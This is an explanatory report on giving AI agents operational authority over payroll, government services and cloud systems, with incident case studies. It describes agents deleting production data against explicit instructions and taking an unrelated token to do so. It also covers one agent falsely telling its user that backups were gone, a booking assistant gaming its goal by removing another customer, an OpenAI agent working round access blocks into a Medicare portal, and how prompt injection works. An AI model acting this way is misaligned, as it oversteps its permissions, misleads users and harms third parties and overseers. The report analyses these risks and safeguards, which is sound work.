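# Giving AI systems operational authority over payroll, medical records, finance, utilities and defence: the case for and against

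## What operational authority means and how widely it is being granted

Operational authority is permission for a computer system to change the state of a live system: to pay a wage, alter a medical record, delete a database, open a switch on a power line or fire a weapon. Permission only to view a live system, or to advise a person about it, is not operational authority. Software has held operational authority for decades. A payroll program pays thousands of people at the end of the month without a clerk handling each payment, and a relay in a substation cuts off a faulty circuit without an engineer's approval. Organisations now grant the same permission to AI agents, whose next step nobody has written down in advance.

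An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools are other programs the model can use, such as a database, an email account or a bank's payment interface. A chatbot provides information or suggestions, and its user takes any action. According to The New Indian Express, a conventional program follows a fixed sequence, while an agent can assess the result of an action and try another route if the first one fails.

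That last ability is a large part of why agents are useful and why people worry about them. A fixed-rule payroll program that meets a missing timesheet stops and reports an error. An agent may look for the hours in the door-entry log or an old email from the supervisor, and carry on. The payroll office may welcome this, or it may find that it has paid someone based on a guess. Testing helps less than it would with older software, because an agent can act differently on two occasions when its instructions look identical, as cyber security agencies from five countries note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

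Authority differs from autonomy, although published scales often mix the two. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the grading of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the agent's actions to an observer who can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) comes closer to grading authority, because its lowest level allows the AI only to make suggestions, while higher levels allow it to carry out tasks within set boundaries and, higher still, to start new ones.

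An agent that plans a month of research by itself could rank near the top of such a scale but endanger very little if it has read-only access. Another that waits for a person's command at each step could still have full access to the company's bank account. So the observation in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that most agents are not fully autonomous gives limited reassurance.

### Four levels of authority

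Four grades of authority cover most cases: read, recommend, prepare for approval, and execute. A hypothetical payroll error shows how they differ. A warehouse worker on £15 an hour worked 40 hours last week, but her supervisor entered 32, so her pay looks £120 short.

With permission to **read**, an agent can open the timesheet, the rota and the payslip and tell the payroll clerk where the eight hours went, without changing anything in the payroll. But it may open the wrong file and show a colleague's salary to someone with no right to see it, and nobody can undo that disclosure. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which text planted in the material it reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Etay Maor, chief security strategist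 at the security company Cato Networks, told Verdict that words hidden in an email had led an email-writing agent to abandon its task and send out false information. In a payroll office, the planted words could be in a scanned sick note. How much harm they do depends largely on what else the agent is permitted to do.

With permission to **recommend**, the agent proposes an extra £120 and the clerk enters it. But if the missing hours fell on a Sunday, and the contract pays time and a half on Sundays, the firm owes £180. A clerk who knows the contract will catch this if they check, but they may not check after accepting two hundred correct suggestions in a row. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

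With permission to **prepare for approval**, the agent fills in the correction (employee number, amount, tax treatment, bank account) and leaves it in a queue, where it has no effect until the clerk approves it. This is known as keeping a human in the loop. The protection depends on what the clerk sees and how long she has to look. If the approval screen shows the name and the amount but not the bank account, she can approve a payment to a stranger without realising it. If 300 items are waiting on the afternoon before payday, she will probably approve them all at once.

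With permission to **execute**, the agent sends the correction and the money goes out, so a mistake spreads as fast as the software runs. The agent might infer that the supervisor had underpaid the whole site and pay £120 to each of 600 workers, £72,000 in all, before the clerk has opened her email. What happens next depends on reversibility, which is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effect of an action. Deleting a draft costs nothing. To recover £120 from each of 600 people, the firm must send letters, deduct money from later wages where the law allows, accept a loss on everyone who has since left, and correct its tax and pension records. Underpayment can be worse, because an employer can pay a missed wage a week late but cannot undo the rent payment that bounced in the meantime.

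Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, an agent that explains payslips can read only payslips. One job may need several levels of access. An agent might read timesheets, execute corrections under £50, prepare larger ones for approval, and have no access to bank details. The rule limits both the damage from the agent's own errors and what an outsider gains by taking the agent over.

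### How far the handover has gone

Most adoption figures count the organisations or services that use agents, but they seldom record how much authority the agents have. A firm whose agent drafts memos can therefore be counted the same way as one whose agent pays suppliers.

The United Arab Emirates says it will be the first government to deploy agents on a large scale across its operations. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI (systems built from AI agents) "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Later descriptions of the plan vary. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) describes half the public sector as "run by agents", while Gulf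 News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* describes operations moving to models "supported by" agentic AI. A tax office whose staff consult an assistant before each decision is supported by agentic AI but is not run by agents. The announcements also don't specify whether the 50% is measured in services, transactions or hours of work.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said the target of half came from a review of all government services. Officials judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI and that the risk of a mistake was too high to consider it in the other 30%, according to his remarks in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. The target was therefore within the government's own estimate of what was safe. He did not say how officials had scored the risk, but he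 drew a red line at agents making decisions that affect a person's livelihood. The government has already launched agents for procurement and tax auditing, and either could seriously harm a business if it did more than make recommendations. The published accounts do not specify how much authority these agents have.

Every federal AI agent must connect to what Al Olama called a control tower, which logs its actions for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. He compared the planned permissions to those in a bank, where one employee enters a transaction and another checks it. The comparison fits an agent that prepares an action for approval, but an audit of the log may find a bad payment only after the money has gone.

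Some AI agents in the Emirates already carry out tasks themselves. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes an Abu Dhabi feature that renews certain licences and medical appointments before the customer asks, and a trade-licence renewal that the emirate of Ajman completed through an agent in July. Dubai's transport authority has built an assistant to pay a driver's fines and then renew the vehicle's registration in one conversation. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority says it turned 16 of its 21 services into autonomous, AI-enhanced ones in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 use the same payment-reconciliation framework, so the count probably overstates how many different kinds of work were handed to AI. WAM mentions no agent in control of the power or water network, and it gives no error rates for any of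 these services. AI has narrower authority higher up in government. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 assistants reviews policies and legislation and gives ministers recommendations.

In November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a strategy with further targets. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists a cut of at least 50% in the time government operations take and a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs. The second figure is given without a baseline, so it would be hard to tell whether the target had been met.

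Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is placing more than 50 government entities under new protections for AI systems, including monitoring, auditing and the means to shut a system down, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). The figure, given by Najyb Al Maskari, who directs government cyber security operations there, counts the entities under the department. It does not show how many of them run agents, or how many of those agents can do more than read data. Al Maskari was less worried about an agent making a mistake than about an attacker persuading one to hand over financial records or transfer money in a way that looked authorised.

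The best-known figures for companies come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling". The survey drew 1,719 responses between May and June 2026, and 595 of those who answered the agent question came from the larger organisations. It defines agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow, but the published results do not show whether those steps include changing a live record or paying a bill.

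IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports McKinsey results for organisations of all sizes, in which 12% of respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, 7% in human resources and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. Companies seem to have moved more slowly in the functions that handle money and personal files. The IT figure may matter more than it appears to, though, because an agent that administers servers can sometimes access whatever runs on them.

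The same survey offers only modest support for the claim of financial benefit. Thirty-seven percent of respondents say AI has had some effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, essentially unchanged from 2025. Eighty percent say AI has made them personally more productive. Both figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so they cannot show whether an agent with authority to execute produces a greater financial benefit than one that only recommends.

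### Why access widens

An agent can end up with excessive authority without the organisation ever deciding to grant it, because each extra permission makes the agent more useful right away. A payroll agent that cannot see the leave calendar fails on every correction involving a holiday, and the failures stop once someone connects the calendar. People notice a missing permission when a task goes unfinished, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Maor explains in Verdict that companies hand over capabilities "because you want them to do more".

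Approving 400 payroll corrections a month takes a clerk 20 hours at three minutes each, and if 396 of them were right all along, the checking will look like waste. Greg Harris, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, observes in Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware* that agents now perform work, such as paying suppliers' invoices, that used to need several human approvals. Those approvals were slow partly because they were designed to stop any single employee from both entering an invoice and paying it. Gartner also expects that by 2030 executives will want forecasts of the productivity they lose to security controls. The UAE's April announcement made the pressure for speed explicit by including the pace of adoption in how the government assesses its ministers and directors general.

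The risk also depends on how long an agent keeps its permissions. Harris's colleague Leigh McMullen warned that if an agent keeps high-level permissions indefinitely, a single prompt could make it do an attacker's work. His example was an agent that finds old files, copies them to the cloud and encrypts the originals, which could be routine archiving or ransomware depending on who requested it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that is given broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and whose permissions are checked only at deployment. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments. Al Maskari complained of real agents that their makers had "just left to run".

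These accounts agree, and the mechanism is easy to believe. But they come from analysts, officials and a security vendor, and none includes a count of how often organisations later review what an agent is allowed to do.

### The sectors that observers name as most exposed

The five countries' cyber agencies single out critical infrastructure and defence, where they say agents increasingly operate and support mission-critical work. Prasad Patibandla, of the Centre for Research on Cyber Intelligence and Digital Forensics, told The New Indian Express that agents could eventually receive permission to act in banking platforms, hospital information systems, and the SAP software on which many large companies keep their accounts and payroll. He did not say they already have it. Al Olama, asked about the most extreme risks, pointed to weapons that could decide for themselves whether to kill.

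The reasons differ by sector. Hospitals and payroll offices hold data that nobody can make secret again after a leak. Banks hold money, which can pass through several accounts before anyone notices it is missing. In utilities and armed forces, commands have physical effects, and restoring the software does not repair a pump or reverse a death. Links between systems add to these risks. A hospital agent might one day connect patient records, laboratory results, billing and appointments, and anyone who gained control of it through the least protected of the four could reach the others. Patibandla similarly argued that a defence or police network with no connection to the public internet can still be attacked through a vendor with legitimate access.

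Supporters of giving AI agents this authority believe agents can do much of the work faster, more cheaply and more accurately, which is the promise behind the Dubai Media Office announcement. They also believe that limits, logs and off switches can contain the risk, and that organisations will discover the real problems only by using agents.

People who oppose giving AI agents operational authority, or want it granted much more slowly, argue that nobody yet understands well enough how agents fail, and that each added permission increases the damage a failure can do. Until testing and security practices mature, they would limit agents to low-risk tasks and prioritise being able to undo actions over efficiency, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise.

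## Databases and cloud systems: what agents have done on live systems

Programmers let AI agents change live systems before most other professions let agents change anything, so databases and cloud services have the longest public record of what agents do. A coding agent writes software, runs it and often administers the servers it runs on. Much of this work should be done in a development or staging environment, a copy of the system where mistakes don't affect customers, rather than in the production environment, which has the real customers and data. In two of the incidents below, an agent was working in a development or staging environment when it deleted production data.

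Agents can cause harm in three ways, each with a different remedy. An agent can do damage with access it was given, which is a reason to give it less. It can take a step its user never approved, which is a reason to make it ask first. It can also get into a system where nobody gave it access, and the system's owner then has to keep it out like any other intruder. One incident can combine these, because a credential may permit a deletion that the user's task never called for.

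These incidents do not show how often agents fail, because the reports do not count the agents that did similar work without trouble. The incidents became public because a customer posted about them, a newspaper found sources or a company disclosed its own.

### Deletions and outages within the access granted

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr. This happened during his 12-day experiment with Replit, a service on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them. But both orders were only verbal instructions, and the agent still had a working connection to the live data and permission to delete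 it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version because it had destroyed them all. He tried anyway and the restore worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame the customer. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a review of the causes, NDTV reported. Fortune (2025) lists his fixes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but cannot touch the live system. These fixes limit what the agent can reach or make its mistakes easier to undo, without relying on the agent to follow instructions better.

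The next case, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), involves a much sharper dispute over the cause. AWS is Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing and storage to other businesses. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December, after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. According to The Standard's account of that report, the agent made the changes using a method described as "delete and recreate the environment".

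Amazon acknowledged an interruption but attributed it to "user error", a misconfigured role, and not to AI. (A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.) The company said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that the newspaper's claim of a second outage was false. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the region was one of two in mainland China, and Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon called it brief but did not give its length or describe how it restored the service.

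The two explanations are compatible. If someone gave the role too many permissions, that mistake determined what the agent could delete, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted a whole environment when asked for some changes. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand. That is true, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before wiping a system that customers were using. Amazon's remedy also went beyond correcting one role by making peer review mandatory for production access.

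The dispute returned in March 2026 after a series of other incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026), drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before staff met to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineering team's error caused it and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far. The deletion proves little, since the first draft may have been wrong. But Amazon investigates such incidents internally, so outsiders have only its public statements and the leaks as evidence.

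The PocketOS deletion is better documented, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, wrote about it at length. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. It ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the unit in which Railway keeps a database's files, and that volume held the production data.

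Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the permission came from an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete production data.

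The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, and left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

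Railway eventually recovered the database, as its own Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS had its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site disaster copies, and the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable to the customer. By then PocketOS and its clients had lost a weekend's work, and some of the repairs Crane had made in the meantime would need reconciling.

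A 48-hour delay might have prevented nearly all of this. When someone deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, Railway kept it recoverable for 48 hours in case the owner had made a mistake, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. The two-day wait will harm few legitimate users.

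Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower types already existed, including one limited to a single project. He conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

Railway's computers treated the deletion as authorised because the token was valid, but Crane had not authorised it in any ordinary sense. He had assigned the agent a task in staging, and its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He also describes a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent acknowledged a user's order not to run anything, then ran more commands. By his account, a member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug. Crane concludes that written rules cannot be the only layer of safety. He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself,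 tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the data they protect. The Replit deletion supports his conclusion, since Lemkin's code freeze was also only a written rule. Instructions can make a deletion less likely, but an agent that ignores them still cannot delete anything with a token that lacks permission to delete.

Both agents later wrote explanations that got a good deal of attention. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane's listed the rules it had broken. Neither explanation is good evidence of the cause. A language model generates such an account after the event, as a plausible continuation of the conversation, and a user who demands an explanation for a disaster is likely to get an apologetic one. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could get the data back, the one point he could easily check.

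Amazon treats a badly set permission as the same hazard whoever uses it, while Railway's Abdelwahab, looking at similar facts, thinks agents make the hazard worse. He argues that a person who types a delete command knows why, and knows that production differs from staging even when the software treats them alike. An agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift. He adds that after a mistake an agent tends to keep going, where a person would stop and ask for help. He offers no measurements, and Railway has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools for running agents more safely. But his view fits the PocketOS case better than Amazon's does, because an engineer sent to fix a staging credential would be unlikely to take a token from an unrelated file and delete a volume with it.

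He is less convincing when he claims that an agent using Railway's purpose-built connection cannot "go rogue" because it has a fixed set of tools. Fixed tools limit what an agent can do, but it can still use one of them on the wrong project.

### A booking that removed someone else

ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that somebody's AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. Unlike the businesses harmed by the deletions, that customer had not chosen the software or the supplier involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the case the next day. The assistant had done what its user asked, but had taken a step that the user had not explicitly approved and that the assistant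 could not reverse. The agency classed this as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

The loss was small, and the gym could presumably put the customer back on the list if somebody noticed before the class. But the customer had never dealt with the assistant and had no obvious way to find out what had happened, and the user had little reason to look into it after getting the booking.

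The agency recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve outside services or other users. As with the payroll clerk's approval screen, the protection depends on what the request shows. Most people would approve "Book the Tuesday class?", but many fewer would approve "Remove another member from the waiting list and book the Tuesday class?" The request would have mentioned the removal only if the assistant had identified it as relevant or the booking system had flagged it.

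The gym's system was also partly at fault, because it accepted changes that broke the gym's own rules. The agency warned providers of online services that agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale". An ordinary customer might never discover that a booking page allows changes to someone else's place, or might be too embarrassed to make them. The assistant's user had some right to use the page, but nobody had given the user or the assistant control over another customer's place in the queue.

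### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an agent got into a government system without permission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, ran a statistics portal for researchers.

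The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site had returned blocks amounting to a "no" and that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

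OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company described the information involved as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. Services Australia told its minister much the same and rated the impact as low. Its staff had checked OpenAI's account against the agency's own logs. The test file seems to have done no harm, but the agent had no authority to change a government server by creating it.

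Nobody at either organisation noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August; time zones may explain the difference.) OpenAI had begun the review after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity were intentionally off for that test.

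OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

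Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was not good enough. According to Infobae, he said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. As a result, he said, the company had told the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

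The premier of New South Wales, Chris Minns, said an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described agents' contact with the bureau and two other bodies as "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different visits. At a later hearing Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

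An independent account may not appear soon. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

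The breach is not a basis for estimating how often an agent in a payroll office or a hospital would act outside its authority. Services Australia had not chosen or tested this agent or connected it to anything, and OpenAI was running it without its usual restraints. The size of OpenAI's review also matters, because if one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten, and each would make news.

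The breach is better evidence of what an agent may do when it is refused access. The agent's assignment was harmless, and neither OpenAI nor the government has suggested that an outsider redirected it, yet it kept trying after it was denied the data. An organisation that lets an agent read one database but not another relies on the second database to keep the agent out. The Medicare portal was an ageing system that could not do this, and large organisations often have similarly old software on their networks. An employer that chooses to deploy an agent has an advantage over Services Australia, because it can record the agent's actions and cut it off. But OpenAI also had records of its agent's actions, and it took nearly eight weeks to find the break-in among them.

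### Eight months on a cloud provider's network

One long deployment appears to have gone well. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 AI agents that worked for eight months on a major cloud provider's network infrastructure, across hundreds of data centres. The six authors, who all work at Microsoft, report that the agents made no unauthorised changes and that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain higher permissions.

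An agent in this system never acts on its own authority. Each request carries the credentials of the person who delegated the work, the agent's identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the request. The software allows only what all three permit. If an engineer may change a network device's settings but the agent may only inspect them, the agent cannot change them even when working for that engineer. If the engineer has no access to a data centre, neither does the agent working for her.

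A request must also pass five layers of permission checks. The software checks whether the requester belongs on the platform, whether it may use the tool, and whether it may use the specific function requested. For example, an agent might have access to the service that maps the network but not the one that connects to devices, and within the mapping service it might be able to look up a device but not alter it. The software then checks the values in the request, so a rule can bar an agent from anything whose name marks it as production. Finally, it checks current conditions, so a rule might let an agent act only during a live incident and on no more than ten devices. Most refusals came from the check on values, when an agent asked for something too broad.

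Under the approach that Malik and colleagues call progressive trust, the permission required depends on the operation, and an agent doesn't earn more authority by behaving well. Reading and diagnosis need only a standing permission. Changing a configuration needs an elevated permission that lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can do it only through a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested beforehand. Writing to production needs several people's approval for that single operation, and an agent cannot start the request.

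The agents had no permission to write to the core platform or to network devices, where a mistake could cause a regional outage. They could write to monitoring, office and development systems if each tool's rules allowed it. On the most sensitive systems, they could only read data and recommend actions, which conventional software carried out. There were no unauthorised writes, which is good evidence that the access controls worked, since agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set because the model had made up abilities it didn't have. But this is little evidence of how the agents would use authority to execute actions on those systems, because they never had it.

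The measure also excludes harm that agents do with access they were granted. Under Railway's rules at the time, the PocketOS deletion was an authorised write. Malik and colleagues give no figure for permitted actions that were mistakes, such as running the right playbook on the wrong device. Their design does limit the damage such a mistake can do, since a playbook for repairing a mismatched credential is unlikely to include a step that deletes a storage volume.

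All these numbers come from the people who built the system, and some are hard to reconcile. The paper's summary mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks combined. A table gives 450 agent operations a day, or roughly 110,000 over eight months. Elsewhere the paper reports 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in a measurement period of unstated length. If that period was the full eight months, the playbooks ran about six times a day. One message might set off many operations, which would explain part of the gap. The scale matters because a clean record over 110,000 operations is much stronger evidence than one over 3,558. The count of blocked attempts includes only those the system detected, so an attempt that succeeded unnoticed would not be counted.

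The paper reports that the agents resolved more than 1,400 operational tasks. It does not compare their speed or error rate with those of engineers doing the same work, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The drawbacks are easier to see. The controls blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that read-only access limits what agents can fix alone, and a fault that no playbook covers presumably has to wait for an engineer. The rules on values match text patterns and cannot express every restriction a team might want. When one agent passes its output to another, the second may act on the first one's mistake, and rules written for each agent separately do not fully prevent this. Each team writes the rules for its own tools, which works only if the team knows enough about security. The person who delegated the work must have an active session, so an agent may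 be unable to respond to a fault at night, when nobody is logged in.

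## Payroll and company accounts

In a monthly pay run, the employer collects the hours, applies its pay rules, works out tax, approves the result and sends a payment file to the bank. Until the file is sent, the payroll office can correct a mistake before it affects any worker. Afterwards, the employer has to ask overpaid workers to return money, or pay underpaid workers a shortfall that may already have affected them.

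### Where agents act in a pay run

The hours come from timesheets, leave requests and personnel records. In January, ADP (2026), a payroll company with more than 1.1 million clients, announced agents that work partly on these records. One starts a promotion when a user types a request such as "promote Jordan Smith". A promotion normally changes someone's pay, so if the company has two Jordan Smiths and the user confirms the wrong one, the pay run will include the raise as if it were correct.

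Payroll software applies pay rules, such as overtime rates and allowances. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, says on its product page that its Payroll Agent checks for missing data and upcoming changes to minimum wages.

Next the software works out tax and other deductions, using rules that someone must update whenever the law changes. PYMNTS's *Payroll Leads AI Shift in the Back Office* reports a claim by Globalli, a payroll provider, that AI agents can interpret new regulations and update tax brackets and contribution formulas on their own, keeping a log of the changes. An agent that did this would have authority to execute changes to rules that may apply to the whole workforce. PYMNTS names no employer that has given an agent this authority.

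A payroll manager compares the draft results with the last run and approves them, and the software then creates the bank file. Many of the agents on sale work just before this approval. For instance, an agent from the software company Rippling can turn a messy spreadsheet of bonuses into a payroll run and leave it for review. The payroll company Paychex has a voice assistant that acts later in the process, submitting the payroll when an administrator tells it to. An agent that could also change workers' bank details would add a risk of payment fraud.

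### What Workday and ADP let their agents do

Workday's one-page advertisement *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026) describes a payroll manager, Carla, who used to spend half a day tracing why a pay run looked wrong. In the advertisement, the agent now explains the cause in under a minute and proposes a fix for her approval.

In a mock-up of the approval screen, three workers have moved between companies in the same group, leaving seven outstanding balances, totalling $5,091.70, with their old employers. The agent generates a 14-line payment file, with one line to reverse each balance in the old company and another to enter it in the new one. The user can then press "Submit Changes" or share the file for review. In this report's terms, the agent has authority to prepare for approval. But a second review is optional, so the person who asked for the fix may be the only one who checks it.

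The mock-up also gives the total as $5,091.70 in the list of balances but $5,091.80 in the payment file. This is probably a mistake by whoever made the advertisement, and it is not evidence about the agent's accuracy. But an approver is supposed to notice this sort of difference, and the people who checked the advertisement missed it.

In April, ADP added an agent to its global payroll product that looks for differences between pay runs that may point to a mistake. ADP (2026) says the agent suggests corrections "for HR and payroll teams to review and approve", which is authority to recommend. ADP also says the agent "facilitates" corrections under human oversight. If this means the agent fills in the correction itself, it has authority to prepare for approval. ADP does not describe the agent as correcting pay without a person's consent.

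ADP estimates that the variance feature saves up to 30 minutes per payroll cycle. An employer with one monthly payroll would save at most six hours a year, while a company running separate payrolls in 40 countries might save 240. Neither ADP nor Workday gives an error rate, so a buyer cannot tell how often the agent proposes a wrong fix or misses a real problem. PYMNTS reports a claim by Lift HCM, a payroll services company, that AI-powered payroll systems cut monthly errors by an average of 69%, but PYMNTS does not explain what counted as an error or how the reduction was measured.

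The time savings are easier to believe, because software can trace a strange number through several screens much faster than a person can. But the agent needs only read access to do this. Carla spent her half day finding the cause, and approving the fix takes her a minute or two. Letting the agent execute the fix would save that time but remove her check. The savings would be larger in an office that makes hundreds of small corrections a month.

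### Phoenix, a payroll failure without AI

People who want more automation can fairly reply that payroll already fails without AI, and Canada's federal government is their best example. In 2016 it replaced a 40-year-old pay system with one called Phoenix and moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors, and created 550 at the centre, 460 of them for advisers. Employees immediately began to receive too little, too much or nothing, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Castanet's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* puts the cost of launching and repairing the system at about 5 billion Canadian dollars.

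In the 2024–25 financial year, 29% of employees still had an error in their basic pay or in their pay for temporarily filling a higher post. In the transactions that the auditors examined, about two thirds of the errors came from data entry and about one third from delays. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the pay centre, reports an average pay accuracy of 98.4% at the end of 2025 in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). This conflicts less with the 29% figure than it appears to, because Canada pays its public servants every two weeks. If 1.6% of payments were wrong each time and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one error in a year.

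This is a strong case for agents. Much of the failure comes from people mistyping numbers or sending forms late. An agent could read a form the day it arrives, check it against the employee's contract and query any mismatch. The advisers' current tools are poor. Alex Benay, the official in charge of the pay programme, told staff in March 2026 that advisers have to work out cases with spreadsheets, calendars and calculators alongside the pay system. An agent that made mistakes could still be an improvement, as long as it made fewer than the current arrangement does and somebody could find and correct them.

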